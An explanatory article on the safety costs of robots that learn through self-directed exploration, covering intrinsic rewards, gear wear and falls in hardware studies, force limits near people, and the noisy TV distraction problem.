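# Safety problems in physical robots that learn through self-directed exploration

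## How does a robot learn by exploring on its own?

Self-directed exploration is a form of machine learning in which a robot chooses what to try in order to gain experience, not only to complete a given task. For example, a robot arm might push a cup, record where it slides, and push it again from the other side, although nobody asked it to move the cup. This approach appeals to engineers because the robot can learn skills nobody thought to teach it. But because the robot explores by physically acting on its surroundings, its experiments can break the cup, break the arm, or hurt a person nearby.

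### Learning from reward

Most work on the subject uses reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. For example, a robot arm might be learning to lift a wooden cube from a table. The state is the situation at one moment, described by the angles of the joints and the position of the cube, or by a camera image that stands in for both. An action is a command to the motors. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and at the start it is close to random. After each action the arm receives a reward, which is a number. The designer might set the reward to 1 when the cube leaves the table and 0 at every other moment. A reward that the designer sets for achieving a stated goal, like this one, is called a task reward.

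Learning then means adjusting the policy to raise the discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, lifting the cube now is worth 1, and lifting it a hundred steps from now is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a quick policy scores higher than a slow one.

Many systems also train a world model, which learns to predict what will follow from an action. A good world model lets the arm practice without moving. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses one such system, DreamerV3, which trains the world model on real experience and then trains the policy on sequences of actions simulated inside that model.

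Reinforcement learning methods are highly effective when the reward is dense, meaning that most actions earn a number that helps to tell good from bad (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). The reward for lifting the cube is sparse, because every failed attempt scores 0. Suppose a lift takes five correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. A random policy then succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, or once every eleven or twelve days at ten seconds per attempt. A near miss scores the same as an attempt that never approaches the cube, so failed attempts give the learning algorithm no information about how to change the policy.

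A designer can fix this by hand, for example by rewarding the arm for each centimetre the gripper moves towards the cube. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) objected in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that hand-made rewards do not scale. A robot that learns throughout its life should master thousands of tasks, and somebody would have to write a reward for each one.

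The learner can also compute an intrinsic reward from its own experience, for instance from how surprising an outcome was. The first time the arm knocks the cube and the cube slides, the task reward is still 0, but the intrinsic reward is positive, which makes the arm more likely to touch the cube again. An arm that keeps touching the cube is far more likely to grasp it by chance than one that waves in the air.

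Designers use intrinsic rewards in two ways. The common approach, described in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds them to the task reward: total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward. The weight η should probably shrink over time, because a permanent bonus changes the problem and can pull the final policy away from the best one for the task. Keller and colleagues instead keep the rewards separate. One policy explores for intrinsic reward alone and gathers experience to train the world model, and a second policy learns the task from that model. The task then has no influence on how the robot explores, and neither does the safety of the arm or the table, unless a designer accounts for it.

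### Six intrinsic rewards

Keller and colleagues compare 24 intrinsic rewards, most of which are variations on a few ideas. In the table, s is the current state, A is the action, S′ or s′ is the next state, and ŝ′ is a model's prediction of the next state.

| Intrinsic reward | Formula | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −log p(s) | The robot reaches a state that makes up only a small share, p(s), of its past visits. |
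| Prediction error | ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² | The outcome differs from what the world model predicted. |
| Learning progress | ē(t − τ) − ē(t) | The average prediction error ē in one kind of activity has fallen over the last τ trials. |
| Information gain | D(belief after ‖ belief before) | An observation changes the robot's model of how the world works. |
| Ensemble disagreement | Var(ŝ′₁, …, ŝ′ₖ) | Several separately trained models predict different outcomes for the same action. |
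| Empowerment | max I(A; S′), given s | The robot is in a state from which its choice of action strongly determines what happens next. |

Novelty is the easiest to quantify. If the reward is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of time the arm has spent in a posture, a posture it has held half the time gives 1 bit, and one it has held a thousandth of the time gives about 10. The average reward over all visits is the entropy of the visits, which is highest when the robot spreads its time evenly. A novelty-seeking robot therefore tries to go everywhere, even where its world model already predicts everything correctly. Real sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so working systems usually estimate novelty from the distance to the nearest past experiences instead of counting visits.

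Prediction error and learning progress are both rewards calculated from the world model's errors. When the arm first pushes the cube, the error is large, and it shrinks with practice. Prediction error rewards the robot according to the size of the error, while learning progress rewards it according to how much the error shrinks.

Information gain directly measures how much the robot's beliefs change. The D in the formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Episodic curiosity for avoiding asteroids* illustrates the idea with a person who has not cycled for years. A short ride would show how much skill the person still has, so it has high information gain. A ride on a defective bicycle would show little, because the rider could not tell a lack of skill from a fault in the bicycle. Calculating exact information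 gain takes a lot of computation for large models, so ensemble disagreement is a popular substitute. Models trained separately tend to agree where the robot has plenty of data.

Empowerment differs from the others in rewarding control rather than knowledge. The I in the formula is mutual information, which Belikov writes as the variety of outcomes that can follow from a state minus the variety that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is 2 bits on a grid where four moves lead to four different squares, and zero for an arm wedged so tightly that every command leaves it in the same place. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* says that empowered agents "keep their options open". An engineer can estimate empowerment by training a second model to guess each action from the states before and after it. More reliable guesses indicate that the action had more effect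 on the outcome.

### Uncertainty that data can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

Suppose the arm now rolls a loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten, and its world model contains nothing about this bias. After several hundred rolls, the robot will have a good estimate of the odds. Its ignorance of the bias was epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty, which more data can remove. But the robot still can't predict which face will come up next. Each roll has about 2.2 bits of entropy, compared with 2.6 for a fair die, and even a million rolls won't change that. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, or irreducible.

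The intrinsic rewards respond very differently to the die. If the robot starts out undecided between "fair" and "loaded in this way", a single six raises the probability of "loaded" from one half to three quarters, an information gain of about 0.19 bits. After a few hundred rolls the robot is almost certain, and another six gives it almost no information. Ensemble disagreement also fades as the models converge on the same average, and learning progress falls to around zero once the error stops shrinking. Prediction error does not fade, because it combines the robot's uncertainty about the die with the randomness of each roll, so the robot keeps receiving reward for as long as it rolls the die.

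### From a proposal in 1991 to a robot dog on a play mat

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed artificial curiosity in 1991 in a technical report, *Adaptive confidence and adaptive curiosity*, and a conference paper on "curiosity and boredom" in controllers that build models. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in fruit flies, cites both. According to Kaplan and Oudeyer in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, his design was one of the first to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself, though it was not tested in a complex environment at the time.

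The idea was awkward to apply to a physical robot, because the robot has to compare its prediction errors within one kind of activity. Kaplan and Oudeyer explain that a robot that simply compares its overall error now with its overall error a moment ago will typically alternate between jumping at random against walls and standing still, since going from a wild activity to a quiet one registers as a large drop in error. But a real robot can't easily tell which experiences belong to the same kind of activity, because it never meets exactly the same situation twice and nobody has given it a list of activities.

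Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris developed an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It stores every experience and begins by treating them all as one region. When the number of experiences in a region exceeds a set limit (50 in the first version), the algorithm splits the region in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes on each side as uniform as possible. Each region has its own predictor and a record of that predictor's errors. Learning progress in a region is the average of its earlier errors minus the average of its recent ones, typically over windows of about 25 errors set 15 trials apart.

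Oudeyer and colleagues first tested their exploration method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could emit sounds near a toy. One band of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stop, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot tried everything for about 250 actions, then concentrated on the band that made the toy jump, then on the band that made it stop, and largely ignored the random band. Across 100 repetitions, it learned the harder of the two predictable bands about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

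The best-known experiment in the field, *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004), placed a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and one it could bash with a leg. The robot could not walk. It chose among three pre-built behaviours, which were controlled by five numbers: the pan and tilt of the head, the strength and angle of a bash, and the depth of a crouching bite. Three binary sensors detected whether a marked toy was in view, whether something was in the mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of the nose. Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next one.

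At every step, the robot sampled possible actions, identified the region each belonged to, and carried out the one whose region had recently shown the most learning progress. It sometimes picked an action at random instead, typically 20% of the time in the 2004 report and 35% in later ones. Without those random actions, it might never have returned to a region that showed little progress early on. The researchers simplified the robot's choice by having it look only one step ahead and ignore the discounted return, so that they could study the reward by itself.

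In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe most fully, the stages were these:

1. The robot mixed all its actions evenly, seldom saw a toy and almost never bit or bashed one.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only turned its head.
3. It bit in every direction, then bashed in every direction, without aiming at the toys.
4. It went back to looking, now around one of the toys, as the toy passed in and out of view.
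5. It bit the toy that it could bite, often with success, and later did the same with bashing.

In the last phase described in the 2004 report, well-aimed actions were sometimes 30 times as frequent as under random choice. A physical run took most of a day, so to gather statistics the researchers fitted a model of the playground to several thousand recorded real actions and ran the algorithm on it 200 times. The simulated robot went through a period of reliable biting in every run and of reliable bashing in 78%. The full sequence, from looking to unaimed actions to aimed ones, appeared in 34%. *Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) added a second robot that imitated the learning robot's sounds whenever the learner looked at it while vocalising. By the end, the learner was "talking" to the second robot.

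Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, rightly stress that nobody had programmed these particular achievements as goals. But people had chosen much else, including the three behaviours, the visual tags on the toys, and the pause that let everything settle. Those choices also kept the robot fairly safe. It could not leave the mat, and instead of controlling its motors directly, it could only adjust a few settings for movements that engineers had already written.

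### Use in current robots

Rayyes (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, found that most work on self-directed exploration had stayed in simulation, and attributed this to the number of trials the methods need and the wear those trials cause on the robot. The exceptions include experiments with a curiosity-driven iCub (a child-sized humanoid) and a Sawyer robot arm.

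Several recent studies also use simulation, often with good results. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained a simulated wheeled robot with an arm to obey commands such as "push left red pillar". The robot practised 60 of the 180 possible commands. With an intrinsic reward for information gain, it then carried out 85.1% of the unpractised ones, compared with 41% without that reward. Curiosity mostly made learning faster, since the robot without it reached 80.8% when trained for twice as long. Halving the training could also halve the wear on a physical robot, provided that curious trials are no rougher than ordinary ones.

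*Learning to See through Action* (2026) rewards simulated robot arms, one of them with a human-like hand, for errors in their visual model and their world model. Rewarding both errors led to faster learning and a more accurate visual model than rewarding visual error alone. Keller and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 25 simulated control tasks. After a million steps of exploration without a task, many of the intrinsic rewards produced world models good enough to match a robot trained on the task itself. In a harder game of gathering and crafting, the best reward reached 51% of the performance achieved by training on the task. Rewards based on prediction did best overall, and plain prediction error did very well in the game, although it does not distinguish surprises the robot can learn to predict from random events.

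Some roboticists who work on delicate contact use alternatives to curiosity signals. *PlayPolicy* (2026) trains dexterous robots on recordings of human play, on the grounds that these signals encourage broad exploration but do not steer a hand towards safe contact with objects.

In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues described how a robot that seeks out whatever its model predicts worst might discover that running fast into a wall produces an unpredictable bounce, and keep doing it. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the robot would never learn to predict it.

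That wall illustrates three different problems. The first is the distraction trap, a source of endless surprise that holds the robot even though it can learn nothing more there. The second is damage-seeking, in which the collision itself earns the reward, so the robot has a reason to keep colliding whether or not anything in its objective represents harm. The third does not depend on curiosity. A robot that moves at random, or is rewarded only for crossing the room, will probably also hit the wall several times before it learns to avoid it, and those impacts do just as much harm.

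## What does trial and error cost a physical robot and the people near it?

A physical robot that hits a wall may be damaged, and often somebody has to pick it up, whereas a simulated robot restarts undamaged. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that two-legged robots typically need tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable walk, which would take months of continuous running on hardware. Nearly all research on walking therefore starts in simulation. Some newer algorithms need only tens of thousands of steps, which makes learning on the robot itself practical, but the robots still fall and need repairs.

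### What a simulator leaves out

A robot's parts change as it works. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) describes a robot hand whose fingers gradually came loose with use. The hand also bent under load, often missed messages to and from the computer, and overshot its joint targets, so the researchers restricted its speed and range of movement. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Open Ant* that motors also heat up, which is hard to simulate. A physical robot also can't pause while its computer calculates the next command. A robot that walks at 0.85 metres per second and gets 40 commands a second travels about 2 centimetres between commands.

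Starting again also takes time. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, measured this with a small robot arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and then back, so that each task set up the other. In 51 minutes of robot time, the arm made 79 valid attempts, 58 of them successful, and a person stepped in 11 times, often because the arm had knocked the cube out of reach. Failed attempts took 20% to 26% of the robot's time, depending on the rule for retrying. Checking the result and returning to a fixed starting pose took another quarter. Without that return, the policy for placing the cube failed five times out of five. Each success took at least 7,690 degrees of joint movement, or about 21 full turns in total across the joints. These policies had already finished training, and an arm that was still trying random actions would probably have failed more often.

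Simulators can also mispredict which behaviour is safe. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot with a built-in trotting rhythm. The simulated robot never fell, but the physical one fell 38 to 43 times per run, partly because the rhythm kept pushing joints close to their limits and triggering a safety stop. When Lupu and colleagues transferred ten walking policies from simulation to a real robot, all worked to some degree, but the best one in simulation ranked sixth on the hardware.

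### Why random commands wear out gears

Many robots explore by adding random noise to the commands their policy chooses. The simplest kind, white noise, is a new random number at every step, so a motor may push forwards and then backwards a fraction of a second later. Gear teeth have a small gap between them, called backlash. When the motor reverses, the teeth cross the gap and strike each other on the opposite side. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports jerky movement of this kind on three real robots and warns that it can damage motors.

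White noise is also a poor way to explore because most of the random pushes cancel out. If each command turns a joint one degree in either direction, 100 independent commands will typically leave it only about 10 degrees from where it started. If all 100 pushes went the same way, it would turn 100 degrees. Correlated noise falls between these extremes because each push resembles the one before. In *Fade to... Red?* (2026), more strongly correlated noise made a robot arm move more smoothly and reach a wider area. Correlated noise helps most with heavy parts, which need several similar pushes before they move much, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

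Travelling further can make a walking robot fall, though. Rapid jitter partly averages out before the body has time to move, while a steady push in one direction can tip it too far to recover its balance.

### The Delft study: worn gears against falls

Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues compared these two kinds of damage in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (2017). Their two-legged robot, Leo, at Delft University of Technology, had aluminium gears that could withstand only about five minutes of learning to walk from scratch. More experiments would have kept breaking the robot, so the researchers compared nine ways of choosing actions in a simulator, with 50 runs each.

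Leo received a command about 30 times a second, and each command set a motor to one of seven voltages between −10.7 and 10.7 volts. An attempt lasted 25 seconds or until Leo fell. The reward favoured walking fast without wasting energy. The researchers scored each method on its return, its falls and the fatigue of its gears, which they calculated as

J = Σ 1 / (45 × Nₖ)

The sum covers every moment k at which the torque on a gear changed direction. Nₖ is the number of full back-and-forth loadings at that torque the gear could survive, and 45 is the number of teeth that share the load. If Nₖ is 1,000, each reversal uses up 1/45,000 of the gear's life, so a motor that reversed at every command would break the gear in about 25 minutes. J = 1 means one worn-out gear, so J is roughly the number of replacements needed during learning.

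In the table, "PADA" stands for Previous Action-Dependent Action, which allows only small changes in voltage. "OU" stands for Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a correlated noise that drifts slowly. "Greedy" means choosing the action with the highest expected return.

| Method | How it chooses an action | Gears worn out (J) | Minutes to first gear failure | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Best-known action, no added noise | 68.7 | 4.4 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
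| ε-greedy | Greedy, with a completely random action 5% of the time | 79.1 | 4.4 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| PADA | Previous voltage or one step either side, with 5% random choices among these | 1.9 | 339 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | As PADA, with up to two steps either side | 4.9 | 73 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU | Greedy, plus drifting noise at every step | 58.3 | 5.2 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| ε-PADA | Greedy, with a small random change from the previous voltage 5% of the time | 55.5 | 4.4 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
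| ε-OU | Greedy, with drifting noise added 5% of the time | 63.2 | 4.4 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| OU-PADA | Best action within one step of the previous voltage, plus drifting noise | 2.9 | 378 | 12,435 | 2,811 |
| AC-OU | Greedy, with a random action close to the previous one 5% of the time | 49.7 | 4.4 | 2,348 | 1,951 |

With PADA, Leo wore out about 98% fewer gears than with ε-greedy but fell 44% more often. The researchers suggest that Leo sometimes needed a sudden reversal to catch itself. Under PADA, going from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other takes six commands, or about a fifth of a second. PADA-2 halves that time. With it, Leo fell 42% less often than with PADA but wore out more than twice as many gears.

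OU noise led to the highest return and by far the most falls, roughly one every two seconds over a run of about eight simulated hours. At the study's settings, the noise keeps 99.9% of its value from one command to the next. It can therefore build up to several volts, and it takes about half a minute to fade, longer than a whole attempt.

But smooth noise doesn't always cause more falls. With the same noise on only 5% of steps (ε-OU), Leo fell 41% less often than with ε-greedy, with about the same gear wear. The number of falls seems to depend on how often the noise is applied as well as how smoothly it changes.

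The greedy method added no random actions, yet it still wore out about 69 gears, a difference from ε-greedy's 79 that is well within the statistical uncertainty. Most of the wear must therefore have come from the policy itself, which kept switching between very different voltages while it learned. Smoothing only the exploration noise would not have protected Leo's gears. The methods that did protect them limited every command, including the ones the policy had chosen as best.

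None of the nine methods minimised both kinds of damage. The researchers recommend PADA and its close variants for a robot like Leo, with fragile gears and some ability to withstand falls, and the greedy, ε-PADA, ε-OU or AC-OU methods where falls do more harm. Their fatigue score leaves out the impact of falls and footsteps. After learning with OU noise, Leo's swinging leg moved at 0.87 metres per second just before the heel landed, compared with 0.66 after ε-greedy, so OU probably causes more damage than the table shows. Koryakovskiy's thesis, *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* (2018), adds slow learning, inaccurate models and control delays as indirect causes of damage to Leo.

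### Falls, repairs and human help in recent experiments

Bohlinger and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot, weighing 12 kilograms, that could learn to walk forwards from about eight minutes of experience. The full sessions took 17 to 40 minutes because people had to put the robot back on its feet after each fall and turn it round at the edge of the training area. It fell between 6 and 43 times per session. In the session that produced the fastest walking, it reached 0.85 metres per second after 15 falls. In the session with only six falls, the robot was supposed to learn to walk in any direction but learned to stand still, so counting falls without checking what the robot learned can be misleading. A robot that first learned to get up by itself would need less help, though it would still hit the ground.

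In simulation, the same researchers found that smoothing the commands with a filter reduced falls, whereas PADA's limit on Leo's commands increased falls. One likely reason is that a four-legged robot needs fewer sudden corrections than a two-legged one. The type of filter also matters, because theirs smooths slow changes strongly but lets fast ones through, so the robot could still react quickly.

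Lupu and colleagues designed their robot, a four-legged machine about the size of a large dinner plate, to survive exploration and be cheap to repair. It practised for 80 minutes per run, with five runs for each learning algorithm. One leg broke, possibly because of a missing screw, and the researchers repaired it within ten minutes. They also had to stop some runs to untangle the robot from its own cables. On earlier versions, the feet and plastic gears had worn down, a hip cover had broken, and the legs and outer shell had cracked. To protect the hardware, the researchers shortened one algorithm's opening period of purely random actions from about ten minutes to four, and the robot still learned about equally well.

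A larger robot can learn without falling. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports five trials in which a 60-kilogram four-legged robot learned to walk, each lasting almost an hour including resets. The robot's support frame did not help it balance. The learning method continually adjusted how much the reward counted relative to the penalties for unsafe movement. Five trials are too few to show that falls are rare, and a robot this heavy could do far more damage in a fall than the 12-kilogram one.

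Another robot can also catch the one that is learning. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a 3.4-kilogram humanoid from a robot arm by four elastic ropes. The arm follows the humanoid as it walks on a treadmill, senses when the humanoid is losing its balance, and lifts it back into position. With 20 minutes of practice, the humanoid doubled its walking speed. It fell often and learned more slowly when the arm gave too little help at the start. Too much help led it to rely on the arm and do badly once the support was lower.

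For robots that handle objects, a person often takes over just before something goes wrong. This help is needed most early in training, when the policy is least capable. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a trained operator controlled 15% to 20% of the robot's steps early in training and 0% to 3% near the end. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method that reached 100% success on dexterous tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours, by which time the robot needed no help.

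Stronger hardware also helps. The robot hand in *ORCA* (2025) worked for more than seven hours before the researchers chose to stop. But it was repeating a skill copied from human demonstrations, which is probably much gentler on a hand than exploration.

### When a person is within reach

In *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) explain that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Breaking a cup to learn this way may be acceptable, but injuring a person's hand is not. A human supervisor can step in, but Gu and colleagues consider the labour required prohibitive for complex real-world tasks.

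Engineers limit the harm from contact by capping both the robot's force and its pressure, which is force divided by contact area. A force of 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, produces 14 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, and 140 through a corner of one square centimetre. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets separate limits for different parts of the body. If the robot traps a person against something, the force limit is 140 newtons for the chest and 65 newtons for the face. For a brief blow to the chest, from which the person can recoil, the limit is 280 newtons. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this material.

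The specification also relates force to speed by treating the body as a spring:

F = v × √(μk)

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, k is the stiffness of the part of the body it hits, and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. For an arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms and an adult's chest, the square root is about 333, so the arm reaches the 280-newton limit at roughly 0.84 metres per second. An engineer can check a fixed movement against such a limit once, but a learning robot may change its speed, path or the object it is holding, so the limit has to apply to every movement it could make, including those it hasn't discovered yet.

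Standards and law take a similar approach. ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery, covers only systems designed to act within specified limits. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, the control systems of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves after sale.

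The regulation requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour if they perform a safety function. This could cover a learned system that detects people and stops the arm, but it would not cover one that only chooses how to grip a box, even if a bad grip could drop the box on someone's foot. The regulation also exempts machinery specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, where most robots that learn by exploration still work.

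## Why does a curious robot get stuck on noise?

A robot that seeks prediction error can earn reward forever from something random, such as the loaded die. Researchers usually call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious learner finds a television showing random static and never leaves it.

### A screen and a door

Suppose a robot can look at a screen or push a door. The screen shows +1 or −1, each half the time. If the robot's world model predicts the number p, its average squared error is

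½(1 − p)² + ½(−1 − p)² = 1 + p²

This is smallest when p = 0, a number the screen never shows, and even then the squared error stays at 1. The door swings the same way at every push. The robot's squared error for the door also starts at 1, but suppose it halves with each push, to 0.5, then 0.25.

The table shows how much reward each visit earns. Learning progress is the fall in average error between one visit and the next. For ensemble disagreement, suppose that several models each learn from their own samples of the numbers on the screen and predict the average of those samples. Disagreement is the variance of these predictions, which is 1/n after n samples each. For the door, suppose disagreement shrinks as fast as the error.

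| Visit | Prediction error: door | Prediction error: screen | Learning progress: door | Learning progress: screen | Disagreement: door | Disagreement: screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Total of 100 visits | 2 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 |

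When the reward is prediction error, the robot gets the same reward from the screen and the door on the first visit, but twice as much from the screen on the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever has a return of 100, while pushing the door forever has a return of about 2. The policy with the highest return is to stay at the screen, so the robot stops pushing the door before it has learned how the door moves, and never finds out what is behind it.

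In this idealised case, rewarding learning progress keeps the robot from getting stuck on the screen. Rewarding disagreement lets it escape, but slowly. On the tenth visit, the robot still gets about 50 times as much reward from the screen as from the door, because averages of random numbers settle more slowly than the robot learns a regular movement.

A robot rewarded for prediction error would stay at the screen even with a better learning algorithm, because staying there earns the most reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the learner makes a permanent choice. It can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which a display goes dark, or it can keep the display, which responds to each button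 press with partly random digits and colours. The learner already knows the rule behind the display and can learn nothing more from it, yet every policy that maximises discounted surprise keeps the display. Maximising empowerment leads to the same choice, because the buttons give the learner some control over the digits.

Rewarding information gain leads to the right choice here as long as later rewards count for less. Without discounting, both choices eventually add up to the same 2 bits, because a learner that watches for long enough becomes almost certain about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues also proved that if the number of possible worlds is finite, total information gain always scores better exploration above worse. But engineers usually have to approximate information gain, and a robot can still get stuck on noise if the approximation counts noise as information.

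### Where a robot finds noise

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) list three sources of randomness: noisy observations, such as static on a television; noisy movements, such as a robot slipping; and actions with random results, such as flipping a coin. They also describe a case without randomness. If a robot arm picks up a bunch of keys, the position of each key follows from ordinary mechanics but is so hard to predict that the arm could keep playing with the keys and ignore everything else on the table.

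*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about weak models and limited views. A person who steps out from behind a shelf surprises a robot that couldn't see behind it, even if the person walks the same route every day. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that keeps watching another robot because it does not understand what the other is trying to do.

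A curious robot gets stuck on noise only if some place or action brings more noise than the alternatives, such as loose gravel where the wheels spin, or a busy doorway. If a camera adds the same flicker to every image, every action earns the same extra reward, so the flicker doesn't lead the policy to favor one action over another.

Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent (the learner that controls the movements) started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching it. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal. When prediction error was added to the reward, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

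The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably if the experiment ran long enough. The task reward probably helped, because it gave an agent that happened to reach the goal something besides the television to aim for.

The remote control matters because one of the two versions tested had a partial defence against noise. That version measured prediction error only on image features that help identify which action the agent took. Those features should leave out static that the agent can't influence. But with a remote control, the agent's actions change the picture on the television, so the defence fails.

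An agent can also make noise with ordinary actions. In the video game Bank Heist, the banks move to random places whenever the player's car leaves the maze and comes back. Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe a curious agent that repeatedly left and re-entered the maze, dropping dynamite without being able to predict when it would explode. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) addresses a similar habit, in which an agent keeps firing because each shot changes the view. The paper's method bases the reward on how many steps separate the current view from those in memory. The view after a shot is only one step from the view before it, so it does not count as new.

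### Rewarding disagreement

Pathak and colleagues proposed ensemble disagreement as a remedy. They trained five world models, each with different starting values and a different random sample of the robot's experience. They rewarded the robot according to the variance of the five models' predictions.

The robot should be rewarded for variance in the models' predictions, not in their errors. If the true value is 0 and two models predict +1 and −1, their errors are the same size even though the models disagree completely. In tests on video games, rewarding the variance of the errors did significantly worse than rewarding the variance of the predictions.

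The simplest test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After many examples, prediction error still gave a much higher reward for the 1s. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both.

In a maze like Burda and colleagues', the two rewards did about equally well without the television, but disagreement did better with it. Disagreement also did better in video games that, at each step, were as likely to repeat the previous command as to carry out the new one.

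The same study includes the best-known test on a physical robot. A Sawyer arm with seven joints worked at a table with three objects on it, which it viewed through a colour and depth camera. For each action it chose one of 224 × 224 points on the table, one of 16 angles, and whether to push or grasp, giving about 1.6 million options. It had no task reward. The researchers used 20 objects for training and another 10 for testing, and they replaced the objects by hand after 100 interactions or when the table was empty.

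After 700 training interactions, each policy ran for 80 steps with objects the arm had not encountered before. The policy trained on disagreement touched an object in about 67% of steps, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for the policy trained on prediction error.

The comparison changed both the reward and the training method, so these results don't clearly show that disagreement protects a real robot from distraction, though they are often read that way. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions, so a computer can directly calculate how a slightly different action would change the reward and adjust the policy accordingly. Prediction error also depends on what actually happens on the table, so for that reward the researchers used REINFORCE, an older method that tries actions and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, but needs far more data. In simulation, the direct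 method learned to touch an object about ten times faster than REINFORCE.

The 1% also seems too low for a distracted robot. An arm that seeks prediction error should be drawn to objects that tumble unpredictably, so it should touch them more often than a random arm does, not less often. The researchers say that this policy seems to have collapsed. The experiment is good evidence that a real arm can use disagreement to learn to find objects in under 1,000 examples, but it provides little evidence about noise because the table held no equivalent of the television.

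Disagreement failed on some kinds of noise in later tests. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents an extra action that filled the next image with noise. Agents using ensembles coped well in a simple grid world. They got trapped in the games Mario and Space Invaders, where the action brought up random photographs, and in Mario completely random pixels distracted them even more. The researchers suggest that the models never converge if the noise has too many different forms. In the screen example, 1/n falls quickly because only two numbers can appear, but five large networks can disagree in many more ways about a television with thousands of possible pictures.

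### Estimating how much is noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to measure the noise and subtract it. Their world model has two outputs, a prediction of the next image and a prediction of how much the real image will vary around it. The reward is

squared error − w × predicted variance

where w is a weight. For the screen, the squared error is 1 and the variance is 1, so with w = 1 the reward is zero. The network learns the variance v by minimising

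squared error / v + λ log v

The first term penalizes predicting too little variance, and the second too much. The best v is the average squared error divided by λ, so λ = 1 gives an accurate estimate and λ = 0.1 gives one that is ten times too high.

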